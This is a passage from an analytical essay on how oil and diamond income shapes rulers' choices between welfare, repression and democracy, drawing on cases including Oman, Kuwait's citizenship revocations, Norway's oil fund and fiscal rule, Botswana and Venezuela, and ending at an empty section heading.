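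Public goods such as health care and free movement of information make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but some of them also help people organize a revolt. A leader who depends on taxes has to accept that risk, while a leader with enough oil can cut public goods and lose little revenue. In statistical tests, governments with oil income or foreign aid responded to revolutionary pressure by providing fewer public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while governments without such income provided more and became more democratic.

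Freedom of assembly, a free press and open government are the public goods that help rebels most, while clinics help them much less. A ruler who follows this logic could therefore build hospitals and ban political parties, as Qaboos did.

Rentier theorists such as Beblawi and Luciani expected oil states to buy the acquiescence of most of their population with jobs, services, subsidies or money, a practice called *co-optation*. Their theory describes the Gulf well, but Eibl and Hertog object that it doesn't explain why a ruler who could keep the money would spend it.

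Most statistical studies have linked resource income to worse health and education, but many of them are flawed because they compare countries with the same GDP per person. Suppose oil raises a country's income from $3,000 to $20,000 per person, and child mortality falls from 80 to 40. Countries that reached $20,000 through industry might have a rate of 10. The oil country would look bad in comparison, even though oil had halved its child mortality. According to Eibl and Hertog, the few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education. These findings are still averages, which hide the differences between countries such as Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

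### When sharing pays

An example with invented numbers can reconcile the two predictions. Suppose a ruler has 100 in oil income, keeps whatever is left after spending, and loses everything if overthrown. Welfare costs 10 and lowers the chance of overthrow to 3 percent. Repression costs 4, but its effect depends on whether soldiers obey.

| Threat | Ruler's choice | Money left | Chance of survival | Expected income |
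|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (15 percent) | Do nothing | 100 | 85% | 85.0 |
| Serious | Pay for welfare | 90 | 97% | 87.3 |
| Serious | Repress, and soldiers obey | 96 | 97% | 93.1 |
| Serious | Repress, but many soldiers defect | 96 | 88% | 84.5 |
| Slight (5 percent) | Do nothing | 100 | 95% | 95.0 |
| Slight | Pay for welfare | 90 | 97% | 87.3 |

A purely selfish ruler shares oil money only if the threat of overthrow is serious and repression is unreliable. With these numbers, spending on welfare is better for the ruler than doing nothing once the chance of overthrow exceeds 12.7 percent. Anything that makes soldiers more dependable, such as recruiting them from abroad, gives the ruler less reason to share.

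A ruler who lives on taxes has another reason to spend. If 10 spent on schools eventually brings in 12 of additional tax, the ruler gains 2 and would build the schools even if nobody threatened a revolt. An oil-funded ruler gets almost none of this return, so welfare spending benefits the ruler only if the added political safety is worth the money.

Whether a ruler shares also depends on the amount of oil money. If the ruler had only 40, the same welfare would still cost 10, so sharing would be worth 29.1 and doing nothing 34. A poor ruler may therefore be in as much danger as a rich one and still not find welfare worth the cost.

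The example covers a single year, which makes rulers look more shortsighted than many are. If keeping power is worth another 400 in future income and the 10 is a one-time cost, sharing becomes barely better even when the threat is only 5 percent. The example also assumes that welfare always reduces the danger. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes from a model that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving away a small share can trigger it. In the model, payments directly to people prevent conflict more effectively than payments to local governments, and some payments prevent conflict by strengthening repressive regimes.

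### Oman before and after 1970

Eibl and Hertog used British diplomatic records to trace how Oman's rulers decided whether to share the oil money. Said bin Taimur, Qaboos's father, ruled Oman when its oil income began. He was obsessed with avoiding debt and stalled the few health and education projects he had started. In 1968 he gave 75 percent of the budget to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

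By then Said was facing a revolt that had begun in 1965 in the southern region of Dhofar. In 1968 the rebels adopted a Marxist program and set out to take over the whole country. They mainly objected that Oman remained undeveloped despite its oil, while people in neighboring Gulf states were living better. Said thought schools would make things worse. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats.

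In December 1969 the British consul general doubted that Said could last beyond 1971. The following June a second group attacked the armed forces in northern Oman, far from Dhofar. Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said in July 1970.

Within days, Qaboos was planning schools, clinics and water supplies. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971 and by another 70 percent in 1972. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of pupils grew from 750 to 10,000 in the second half of 1970. As oil income soared, Qaboos could fund both schools and soldiers. Total spending passed 500 million rials in 1975, and 45 percent of it still went to defense and security. British reports described rebels changing sides as services improved. By 1976 the government had won the war with help from Iranian troops.

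Diplomats' records support the claim that Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution, but the diplomats' government had helped put him in power, and they had some reason to present him as a success. Eibl and Hertog reply that the reports were confidential and that the same diplomats had criticized Said freely. The timing is harder to dispute. The government had oil income for several years without building schools, then opened dozens soon after the revolt threatened the capital.

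Said and Qaboos faced the same rebels and had the same oil, but they responded differently because they disagreed about what welfare would do. Said believed that schools would make his overthrow more likely, so he would not have built them even if they had been free. A threat therefore does not automatically make a ruler share the money, but it may also lead to sharing when a ruler who refuses is replaced.

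### Threats to the center and threats to leave

To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog looked at organized mass movements that wanted to change the political system and that country experts judged to be a substantial threat to the government. They separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted a region to break away. National welfare should help against the first kind because both sides are competing over how the government uses its money. Separatists are harder to win over with public services such as clinics, and governments often withdraw services from a rebellious region as punishment.

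Their data began in 1950, and they counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently earned at least $500 of oil rent per person. For each country that faced a threat, they built a synthetic control like those Masi and Ricciuti used for oil discoveries. Their version first estimates trends shared by countries without such threats, such as the worldwide spread of schooling. It then measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat, and uses this to project what would have happened without it. The table gives the average difference between the actual and projected outcomes over the next 15 years.

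| Outcome | Oil-rich, threat to the center | Oil-rich, separatist threat | Oil-poor, threat to the center | Oil-poor, separatist threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrollment (percentage points) | +15.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Primary school enrollment (percentage points) | +9.7 | −8.9 | −5.9 | +11.5 |
| Equal access to basic education (scale of 0 to 4) | +0.22 | +0.36 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
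| Equal access to health care (scale of 0 to 4) | +0.25 | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| Countries behind the secondary school figure | 9 | 4 | 13 | 6 |

Only oil-rich countries with a threat to the central government improved on all four measures. Eibl and Hertog give the most weight to secondary enrollment, because secondary schools are expensive and even poor countries now enroll nearly all children in primary school. The results held when they left out the Middle East, so the Gulf monarchies alone do not explain the pattern.

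The difference between separatist threats and threats to the center is less clear than the secondary school figures suggest. Access to basic education improved more in oil-rich countries with separatist movements than in those with threats to the center, though only five countries had separatist movements. Eibl and Hertog also ran a more conventional regression, which compared changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere. It gave a smaller effect for threats to the center, with coefficients that imply a rise in secondary enrollment of about 8 points rather than 15 for a country with $8,000 of oil rent per person. In this regression, oil was also associated with higher secondary enrollment in countries that faced separatists.

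The main result rests on nine countries, and revolutionary movements do not arise at random. Bad schools might provoke a revolt, for instance, though that would make the later improvement even more striking. The effect appeared for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, perhaps because the left more often demands schools and clinics. Repression also rose after every kind of threat, whether or not a country had oil, so rulers evidently did not treat welfare as a substitute for force.

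Eibl and Hertog did not test the other half of their argument, that oil-rich rulers neglect people who don't threaten them. Equatorial Guinea fits it fairly well. Obiang has mostly faced plots by insiders and foreign mercenaries, which a ruler can counter by paying a few important people and hiring reliable guards. In 1998, separatists on the island of Bioko mounted the best-known armed challenge from below, and the government responded with mass arrests.

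Research on shorter periods is less consistent. Eibl and Hertog cite work by Nimah Mazaheri, who found that oil went with more welfare spending when protests were peaceful and less when they were violent. But in the study of 88 autocracies mentioned earlier, governments responded to mass violence with more spending and more repression, and to peaceful protest with repression alone. Oil wealth was associated with extra spending only when threats were weak or moderate. A government struggling to survive may be unable to open schools, which could explain why the gains in Eibl and Hertog's data mostly took a few years to appear.

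### How many people have to share

A ruler with a given amount of oil can buy off a small population more easily than a large one. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Employment in Resource Dependent Countries* (Ali and Elbadawi, 2012) uses this to explain why Gulf rulers relied on government jobs while rulers in Algeria, Iraq and Syria relied more on their security services.

In their model, citizens revolt unless the public payroll is worth at least as much to them as their chance of winning a revolution. Suppose each citizen values democracy at $10,000 and a revolt would succeed 30 percent of the time. The ruler then has to provide jobs worth $3,000 per citizen. A security force cuts the chance of success to 10 percent, so $1,000 per citizen is enough, but the force itself costs a fifth of all oil income. Take two countries that each earn $20 billion from oil:

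- *One million citizens.* Jobs alone cost $3 billion and leave the ruler $17 billion. Adding a security force costs $4 billion and saves $2 billion on jobs, leaving $15 billion. The ruler prefers to rely on jobs.
- *Ten million citizens.* Jobs alone would cost $30 billion, which is more than the country earns. A security force and a smaller payroll together cost $14 billion and leave $6 billion. The ruler prefers to repress and hire fewer people.

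This result depends on two assumptions. Ali and Elbadawi assume that the security force costs more as oil income rises, because the ruler has to pay its commanders enough that they don't seize the oil for themselves. They also assume that citizens don't hope to gain more from a revolution as oil income rises. If citizens expected to divide the oil money after winning, the ruler would have to spend more to satisfy them as oil income grew, and population size would no longer affect the ruler's choice.

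The data fit the model reasonably well. Between 2000 and 2007, the median Gulf monarchy scored 6.1 on a scale of government abuse where 8 is best, compared with 2.8 for the more populous Arab oil producers. However, Iraq and Sudan were at war for much of that time, which lowered their scores, and the period ended before Bahrain's crackdown in 2011. Across a wider sample of countries, each extra dollar of resource rent per citizen was associated with about 10 cents more in public wages per citizen. Higher rent was also associated with a lower risk of regime change, but only in countries that earned more than about $317 per person. Egypt was slightly below that threshold, while Algeria, Syria and Iraq were above it.

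Population size can't explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, since their rents per person were nearly equal and Equatorial Guinea had fewer people. Rent per person seems to determine whether a ruler can afford to share widely, but Eibl and Hertog's argument about threats better explains whether the ruler wants to.

### Whether welfare outlasts the threat

Rulers who share oil money out of fear may keep sharing it after the danger has passed. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government still provides generous public services. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programs are hard to reverse because people come to rely on them, and cutting them gives the opposition a cause that many people share.

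Their statistics add less to this than they seem to, because a country counted as threatened for the rest of the period once a serious movement had appeared, even if the movement collapsed two years later. The estimates show that schooling stayed higher for 15 years after a threat began, but not how much of the gain survived in countries where the threat had ended. Gulf rulers have cut fuel subsidies since 2014, which suggests that rulers can withdraw some benefits, at least while they keep salaries, schools and hospitals.

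### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

A government can also spend less on welfare by reducing the number of people entitled to it, without cutting what each remaining recipient gets. In the worked example, excluding a fifth of the population would lower the cost of welfare from 10 to 8 and raise the value of sharing from 87.3 to 89.2, provided the excluded people could not make a revolt more likely. Kuwait may be doing something like this.

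Kuwaiti citizenship brings free health care and education, access to government jobs, subsidized housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025). Since March 2024 the government has been revoking citizenship on a scale unprecedented in the region. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites an independent tracker that had counted 71,059 people in official decrees by April 2026, or 4.6 percent of all citizens. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reports that at least 415 more people lost their citizenship in a single batch in October.

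Many others lose citizenship because they obtained it through someone on the lists. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, puts the total with dependents at 250,000 to 300,000, or 16 to 19 percent of citizens. This estimate is probably too high. Nearly 32,000 of those on the lists were women who had married Kuwaiti men, and their children normally get citizenship from their fathers. For the estimate to be right, the others on the lists would need about five unlisted dependents each.

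The government says it is correcting fraud. Its stated grounds include forged documents, false claims of descent and undeclared second nationalities, and it has used DNA tests to look for fraud. The emir, Sheikh Mishal, has also spoken of returning Kuwait to its "native people." The interior minister came closer to the economic reason when he said, in a television interview reported by Semafor, that a new citizenship law was needed partly to prevent abuse of the welfare benefits that come with citizenship.

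Fraud is a real problem in Kuwait, but it doesn't explain most of the cases. New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had obtained citizenship legally, as wives of Kuwaitis, as children of Kuwaiti mothers, or for services to the country. The last group includes a well-known singer and a well-known actor.

In the Middle East Eye article *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*, an official of the rights group Salam says the campaign was partly a way to keep up welfare and public employment without sinking the economy. But the possible savings are modest. Salaries and subsidies cost the government about 19 billion dinars in the 2025/26 fiscal year, or roughly 12,400 dinars per citizen. Even if all 71,059 people affected had lost an average share of this spending, the government would have saved about 0.9 billion dinars, an eighth of its deficit.

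Many people stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship have not lost their state benefits. In December 2024 the interior minister promised that they would keep the same benefits until they died, according to Saudi Gazette's *Kuwait grants benefits to individuals stripped of citizenship* (2024). Arab Times' *Salary Suspension for Women with Revoked Kuwaiti Nationality* (2025) reported the following August that the government had suspended the salaries of women who had been citizens by marriage. A month later the cabinet restored benefits for these women and for people naturalized for their services, according to Arab Times' *Women and Noble Deed Holders Regain Kuwaiti Privileges* (2025). But Stockwood reports that, in practice, people without a valid identity card have lost access to banks, hospitals, schools and pensions. If the government keeps the minister's promise, most of the savings will come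 in later generations, because people who have lost their citizenship cannot pass it on to their children.

Politics, rather than money, explains some of Kuwait's decisions about citizenship. In August 2026 the cabinet approved a draft law to remove the political rights of naturalized citizens who keep their citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). The law would save no money, but most naturalized citizens come from Bedouin families, who had become the main part of the parliamentary opposition. According to an article in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, mass withdrawals of citizenship make it harder to see whether the government is targeting any particular group.

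Kuwait's rulers have widened citizenship when they needed support. In the 1960s and 1970s, a member of the ruling family who hoped to become crown prince, a post that required parliament's approval, registered large numbers of Bedouin as citizens by origin. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. After the Iraqi occupation of 1990–91, the ruling family wanted democratic legitimacy in case of another crisis, and in 1994 parliament gave the children of naturalized citizens full political rights. The present campaign to revoke citizenship grew to its current scale only after the emir had suspended parliament and no longer needed votes. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the government stopped its weekly announcements of people losing citizenship. It resumed them within days of the April ceasefire, with more than 2,000 names.

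## Norway and other democracies with oil

Nearly all the rulers described so far were autocrats before they had much oil money. A few countries have had both large resource incomes and competitive elections. Norway is the usual example of a country where oil did no political harm, although its government has always needed its people.

### How Norway organized its oil

In 1958 the Geological Survey of Norway advised the foreign ministry to discount the possibility of oil off the coast. A gas discovery in the Netherlands soon changed minds, and in 1962 the American company Phillips offered $160,000 a month to explore Norway's whole continental shelf. According to Norsk Petroleum's *Norway's petroleum history*, an official account, the authorities saw this as a bid for exclusive rights and refused. In 1963 the government declared that the state owned everything under the shelf, and two years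 later it awarded 22 licenses covering 78 blocks. In late 1969 Phillips reported finding Ekofisk, one of the largest offshore oilfields ever discovered.

By then Norwegian cabinets had answered to parliament since 1884, women had voted since 1913, and the state was collecting about a third of GDP in taxes. Its officials also had decades of practice licensing companies to build hydropower plants. World Oil (2016) credits this tradition for Norway's caution and contrasts it with Denmark, which quickly gave one consortium a monopoly over its continental shelf.

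Parliament worked out much of the policy itself. Rolf Hellem, a railway worker who chaired its industry committee, took the members to see oil operations in Britain, the United States and Canada. As Gjerde recounts in *The 10 oil commandments*, their report of June 1971 ended with ten principles that all the main parties supported. They included national control of all operations, a state oil company, new industry based on oil, and a ban on burning off usable gas. In 1972 parliament voted unanimously to create the company, Statoil. Lerøen (2019), in *Statoil as a red thread in Norway’s oil model*, writes that the government made policy, a separate agency regulated the industry, and Statoil did business. Angola's Sonangol, by contrast, awarded licenses for decades while also competing in the industry.

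The state took half of every new license. By the early 1980s Statoil was earning so much that politicians in several parties feared its influence. From 1985 the state held much of the company's share of the fields directly, so the money from that share went to the treasury instead of through Statoil. Oil companies also pay 78 percent tax on their profits. In 2026 the state expects 721 billion kroner from petroleum, including 397 billion in tax. Most of the rest comes from its own stakes in the fields and its shares in Equinor, as Statoil is now called.

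Norwegians have argued publicly about spending oil money since 1974, when the finance ministry recommended extracting oil slowly. In October 2026 the government proposed using 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in the 2027 budget, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The parties then bargained in parliament for seven weeks and added 7.4 billion kroner, or about 1 percent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

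### What the Norwegian state needs from its residents

Norway's government still funds most of its spending with taxes. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) forecasts 1,566 billion kroner in taxes from the "mainland" economy, which leaves out oil, gas and ocean shipping. Together with other non-oil income, these taxes cover 79 percent of the government's spending outside the oil sector, and withdrawals from Norway's oil fund cover the rest. In Kuwait, the comparable share covered by non-oil income is about an eighth.

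If Norway abolished its mainland taxes, kept its spending the same, and spent all its oil income as it arrived, it would still have to withdraw about 6 percent of its oil fund every year, roughly twice the rate considered sustainable under its spending rule. This is partly because Norwegians have chosen a large state, with central and local government spending equal to about 60 percent of mainland GDP. A ruler content with a much smaller state could probably fund it from Norway's oil wealth without taxing anyone.

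The government also wants more people to work. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Long-term Perspectives on the Norwegian Economy 2024* (2024) sets a goal of raising employment among people aged 20 to 64 from 80.5 percent in 2023 to 83 percent by 2035. More workers would help staff public services and pay for them as the population ages.

Some of the taxes Norway collects from its mainland economy come indirectly from oil. Mork points out in *The Long Norwegian Boom* (2022) that oil companies bought so much from Norwegian firms after 2000 that they pushed up prices and wages, then deducted those higher costs from their taxable profits. Mork estimates that about half of the oil rent between 2000 and 2019 went to the private sector in this way, although the state had meant to collect all of it. Norwegian hourly wages rose from 88 percent of the Swedish level in 1993 to 110 percent around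 2010. Norway's budget therefore depends on oil more than the accounts show, but the government collects this part of the oil money by taxing people who work.

Norway's government has become a little less dependent on its residents. Taxes outside the oil sector fell from an average of 44.3 percent of mainland GDP in 2000–2009 to just over 40 percent in 2025, according to Statistics Norway. Spending from the oil fund, adjusted for the state of the economy, rose from 9.9 percent of mainland GDP in 2024 to 12.6 percent in 2026, partly to pay for aid to Ukraine.

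Norway is broadly consistent with the better-supported versions of the theory. In one version, oil helps autocrats stay in power, but Norway had no autocrat. In another, governments become less accountable when they stop relying on taxpayers, which Norway's government never did. Norway's experience does refute the claim that a large oil income is enough to ruin a democracy, but it isn't evidence of what would happen to a democracy that replaced its taxes with oil income.

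Norway's careful oil policy doesn't explain why it stayed democratic either. Denmark gave away the oil rights to its continental shelf, and Britain spent its North Sea revenue without saving any in a fund. Both stayed democratic, though they had much less oil per person.

### Botswana, and Trinidad and Tobago

Botswana is a harder test because it was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. Its income came from diamonds. Like oil, they were easy for a government to control and tax, because they lay in deep volcanic pipes that required expensive mines. Diamonds scattered in riverbeds are harder to control because anyone with a shovel can dig for them. Geologists found Botswana's first big pipe in 1967, two years after the country's first general election. The state later owned half of the main mining company, and De Beers owned the other half.

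Botswana has held regular elections ever since. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson credit older Tswana institutions, including public assemblies where people could criticize chiefs, and light British rule that left these institutions intact. The first president, Seretse Khama, also supported giving mineral rights to the state even though the first large mine was on his own people's land. But one party governed for 58 years, until October 2024, when it won only 4 of 61 elected seats after a slump in diamond sales. The president conceded within two days.

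Trinidad and Tobago had an oil industry long before it had democracy. Companies began exporting oil around 1910, while Britain still ruled the islands. In 1937 an oilfield strike grew into a general revolt, which helped push Britain to let all adults vote, starting in 1946. The country became independent in 1962 and took over much of its oil industry in the 1970s. Democracy therefore came after the oil but before the government controlled most of the oil money. Elected government survived an army mutiny in 1970 and a coup attempt in 1990, when gunmen held the prime minister hostage for six days. Here, too, one party governed for 30 years, until it lost 33 of 36 seats in 1986, the year the oil price collapsed.

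### The United States and Canada

Oil gives the American federal government little independence from taxpayers. Private landowners can own the oil under their land, and federal royalties from oil and gas make up less than 1 percent of federal revenue. In March 2026, Krugman's *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?* discussed the charge that the United States was becoming the "last big petrostate." Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, doubted that the country had a resource curse but accepted that the political influence of fossil fuel owners, for example through campaign contributions, was a concern. A government that depends on private donors may listen to them too much, which is a different danger from the one in rentier theory, where oil money lets a ruler ignore private interests.

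States and provinces are a better comparison, because some of them fund their governments partly from oil. The political scientists Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe found that politics was less competitive in American states that depended more on natural resources. In Canada, the Progressive Conservatives governed Alberta from 1971 to 2015 without introducing a provincial sales tax, and lost office months after the oil price collapsed.

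In Botswana, Trinidad and Alberta, resource money seems to have helped one party win elections for decades, and in each place that party lost soon after the money shrank. Other causes contributed, including divided oppositions, and three cases chosen with their outcomes already known don't establish a rule. Still, they suggest that resource income can weaken political competition without ending democracy. Studies that measure only democratic breakdown would miss this effect.

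### Why oil might protect democracy

In *Crude Democracy* (2008), Thad Dunning argues that oil can make a democracy safer where private wealth is very unequal. In the book's model, a poor majority decides how to spend the oil money and how heavily to tax the rich. The rich then decide whether to support a coup, which could land them in prison or exile if it failed.

Oil makes a coup more attractive to the rich because whoever controls the government controls the oil money. But it also makes democracy less costly for them, since the majority can pay for schools and pensions with oil money instead of taxes or seized land. The rich may have only a brief chance to organize a coup, so they worry about what a later government will take from them, and oil leads them to expect lower future taxes.

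The numbers below are invented. In this example, the risk of a coup is as bad for the rich as losing 50 units of money. Each unit of oil money lowers their taxes by one unit until they pay none. After a coup, they would keep half the oil money and have to pay the other half to officers and allies.

| Society | Oil money | Tax a coup would save the rich | Oil money they would gain | Total gain | Is a coup worth 50? |
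|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| Very unequal | 30 | 30 | 15 | 45 | No |
| Very unequal | 120 | 0 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Fairly equal | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Fairly equal | 30 | 0 | 15 | 15 | No |

A moderate amount of oil prevents the coup in the unequal society, but a very large amount once again makes the government worth seizing. In the fairly equal society, where the rich had little to fear from taxes, oil only makes a coup more tempting. Dunning therefore expects oil to favor democracy mainly where inequality is high and the rest of the economy is large compared with oil, as in much of Latin America.

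Dunning counts Botswana as another such case, but it fits only half of his argument. The country was very unequal, because a small elite owned most of the cattle, though diamonds have dominated its economy. The theory gives no reason to think oil helped democracy in Norway, where incomes were fairly equal, so something else must have protected it there.

### Venezuela from 1958 to 2026

Venezuela is Dunning's central case. It had been exporting oil for about 40 years when its last military dictator fell in January 1958. That October the main parties signed the Pact of Punto Fijo, promising to respect the election result and share government posts whoever won. Oil money let elected governments raise wages, build schools and subsidize fuel while business owners paid little tax. Venezuela's democracy survived the 1960s and 1970s, when the armed forces took power in Brazil, Chile and Argentina.

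An earlier attempt had failed, however. In November 1948, a military coup overthrew an elected government that had begun land reform, even though oil income was rising. Oil money alone did not reassure the government's opponents, and the party leaders' promises in 1958 probably mattered too.

Venezuela's oil revenue fell in the 1980s, and its democracy became less stable, as Dunning's theory predicts. In February 1989 riots broke out over higher fuel prices and bus fares, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Army officers attempted two coups in 1992. One was led by Hugo Chávez, a left-wing lieutenant colonel, which fits poorly with the theory's claim that rich elites support coups because they fear taxes. The coup of April 2002 fits much better. Chávez was president by then and had decreed a new land law months earlier, and the head of the main business association took power from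 him for less than two days.

The oil price more than tripled from 2003 to 2008. In Dunning's account this should have stabilized democracy, but Chávez packed the supreme court, punished hostile broadcasters and ended presidential term limits. The model covers only coups by the rich, not an elected president who dismantles democracy while in office. The third row of the table, where oil becomes too large a prize, doesn't explain why the two booms had opposite effects, because oil also supplied more than 90 percent of exports in the stable 1970s.

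The oil price fell again in 2014, a year after Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez, and the opposition won two thirds of the seats in parliament in December 2015. Maduro used the courts to strip parliament of its powers, whereas the governing parties in Trinidad and Botswana accepted their defeats. After the presidential election of July 2024, officials declared him the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition released tally sheets from most polling stations, which showed him losing by more than two to one.

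American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and flew him to New York for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of the same officials, and the United States took control of Venezuela's oil sales. His removal did not in itself restore elected government.

Venezuela's history is good evidence that oil money can help parties and economic elites accept democracy. It also suggests that such a democracy is vulnerable when oil revenue falls, and that the next boom can strengthen a president who wants to end it.

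### Kuwait's elected assembly

Kuwait was never a full democracy, but its rulers shared power with an elected assembly for decades despite having plenty of oil. The demand for an assembly was older than the oil money. Before oil, the rulers depended on merchants for customs revenue and loans. In 1938 leading merchants elected a council that took over much of the government. The ruler closed it within months, after it tried to take control of the oil company's payments.

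Kuwait began exporting large amounts of oil in 1946, and its rulers no longer needed the merchants' money. But they needed political support after Iraq claimed the country in 1961. Kuwaitis elected a body to draft a constitution. The emir approved the constitution in November 1962, and Kuwaitis voted for the first National Assembly in January 1963.

The assembly had 50 elected members, and unelected ministers could also vote on most matters. Only men could vote until 2005. The emir chose the prime minister, always from the ruling family, and political parties had no legal status. But the government needed the assembly's approval for laws and the budget. Members could question ministers in public and remove them one at a time, and a two-thirds majority could override the emir's veto. The assembly also had a say in the succession, and in 2006 it voted to remove an emir who was too ill to rule.

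Kuwait's emirs suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992. During Iraq's occupation, the exiled ruling family promised to restore the constitution in return for support, and the assembly returned after the occupation ended. This fits the view that a ruler shares power when he needs something from his people, even if it isn't money. By 2024, Iraq had not threatened Kuwait for two decades. The weaker threat probably made it easier for Emir Mishal to suspend the assembly, though it can't explain why he did so that year.

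The emir's suspension of the assembly can last until May 2028, and the authorities have prosecuted many former members since it began. On September 5, 2026, Kuwait's highest appeals court gave five of them prison terms of one to three years and convicted 12 others without punishing them, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). Many of the charges concerned social media posts, and some of the men had criticized compulsory fingerprinting. Kuwait has also enacted the law taking political rights from naturalized citizens, as Decree-Law 79 of 2026 (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026). Fewer Kuwaitis will therefore be able to vote if the emir restores the assembly.

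### Why a few cases cannot settle the question

Writers usually attribute Norway's success to the strong institutions it had before oil, its diversified economy, luck, or its late start, which let it learn from other producers' mistakes. The table compares the five main cases on the factors that are easiest to observe.

| Country | Competitive elections before large state income from oil or diamonds? | Diversified economy? | Production began after 1970? | Result |
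|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stayed democratic |
| Botswana | Yes, but only just | No | Yes | Stayed democratic |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Yes | No | No | Stayed democratic |
| Venezuela | No | No | No | Democratic for about 40 years, then autocratic |
| Kuwait | No | No | No | Elected assembly, now suspended |

Botswana and Trinidad stayed democratic without a diversified economy, and Trinidad also without a late start, so neither condition seems necessary. Having elections before the money arrived fits the pattern best, and statistical work by Wiens and colleagues also suggests this. But three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and only four of those combinations occur among these countries. None had a diversified economy without earlier elections, so the table doesn't show whether diversification alone would have protected democracy.

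Countries that held elections before they found oil may also have stayed democratic for other reasons, such as wealth. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that, up to 1990, no democracy richer than Argentina in the mid-1970s had ever collapsed. Norway was already richer than that before it found oil, so its democracy would probably have survived almost any oil policy. Botswana is more informative because it was poor and its democracy was new, but it had only about two million people when its governing party finally lost power, and Trinidad has fewer still.

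Luck is hard to account for when comparing these countries, and so few democracies have had this much resource income that a single accident of geography or leadership can change which explanation appears to fit. Norway's oil was far out at sea, where no region could easily claim it, and the state received little money from it until about 1980, which gave officials a decade to prepare. If Botswana's first big mine had been on the land of a group hostile to Khama, the country's early politics might have been much more violent.

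## Fiscal rules and sovereign wealth funds as limits on rulers

A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund, often built from resource income, and a *fiscal rule* is a standing limit on how much a government may spend, borrow or draw from that income. Governments adopt them to cope with swings in the oil price and to save for the years after the oil runs out. Whether they also restrain a ruler depends mostly on who can change or ignore them. Norway pumped oil for 25 years before it put any of the money into a fund, so the fund can't explain how its democracy survived the early oil years, but it may explain why Norwegian governments still need taxpayers.

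### The parts of a fund

| Part | Norway | How it can fail elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit rule | All of the state's net petroleum income enters the fund | The government decides each year what to deposit |
| Withdrawal rule | Money leaves only for the budget, after a vote in parliament | The ruler spends from the fund directly |
| Investment mandate | The finance ministry sets it; the fund invests only abroad | The fund pays for projects the ruler likes |
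| Managers | The central bank, whose board appoints the fund's chief executive | The ruler chairs the board |
| Audit | A council elected by parliament chooses the auditor | The auditor answers to the ruler |
| Publication | The fund publishes every investment it holds | The law forbids disclosure |

The ban on investing at home has political as well as economic value, because rulers can do little to reward supporters with a fund that owns small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. If a fund builds hotels and railways at home instead, its spending can become a second budget that no legislature votes on, much like the spending of Angola's state oil company.

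### Norway's 3 percent rule

Norway's rule is that spending from the fund should, over time, equal its expected return after inflation. If the government spends only that, the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The government estimated the return at 4 percent when it introduced the rule in 2001. As NHH's *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule* explains, falling interest rates around the world later made that look too optimistic, and the government cut the estimate to 3 percent in 2017.

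The government proposed to use 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. That implies a fund of about 22.5 trillion kroner, or roughly 4 million per resident, the figure in the Poslovni dnevnik headline *Četiri milijuna kruna po stanovniku*. The full 3 percent would have been about 675 billion kroner, and the old 4 percent about 900 billion.

If high oil prices bring the state an extra 300 billion kroner in one year, all of it goes into the fund, and the amount the government can spend rises by 3 percent of that, or 9 billion a year. If oil income falls by the same amount, the budget loses 9 billion a year. A government that spends its oil income as it arrives would have to adjust its budget by the whole 300 billion at once.

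The rule treats unusual tax income similarly, because it applies to what the fund would have to contribute in a normal year. In the original 2026 budget, a change in when employers hand over income tax brought in a large one-time payment, so the actual transfer from the fund was only 452 billion kroner, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. The government still counted its fund spending as 579 billion, so it could not treat the one-time money as room for new programs.

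The rule keeps the budget reliant on taxes at the margin, because once the parties agree on a withdrawal, any further spending has to come from taxes or from cuts elsewhere. In the budget deal of November 2026, the parties took more from the fund to help pay for cheaper bus passes, dental care and a cut in the price of diesel. But they also halved a planned cut in social security contributions, which Teknisk Ukeblad reports will bring in almost 2.5 billion kroner.

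### When Norway has exceeded the rule

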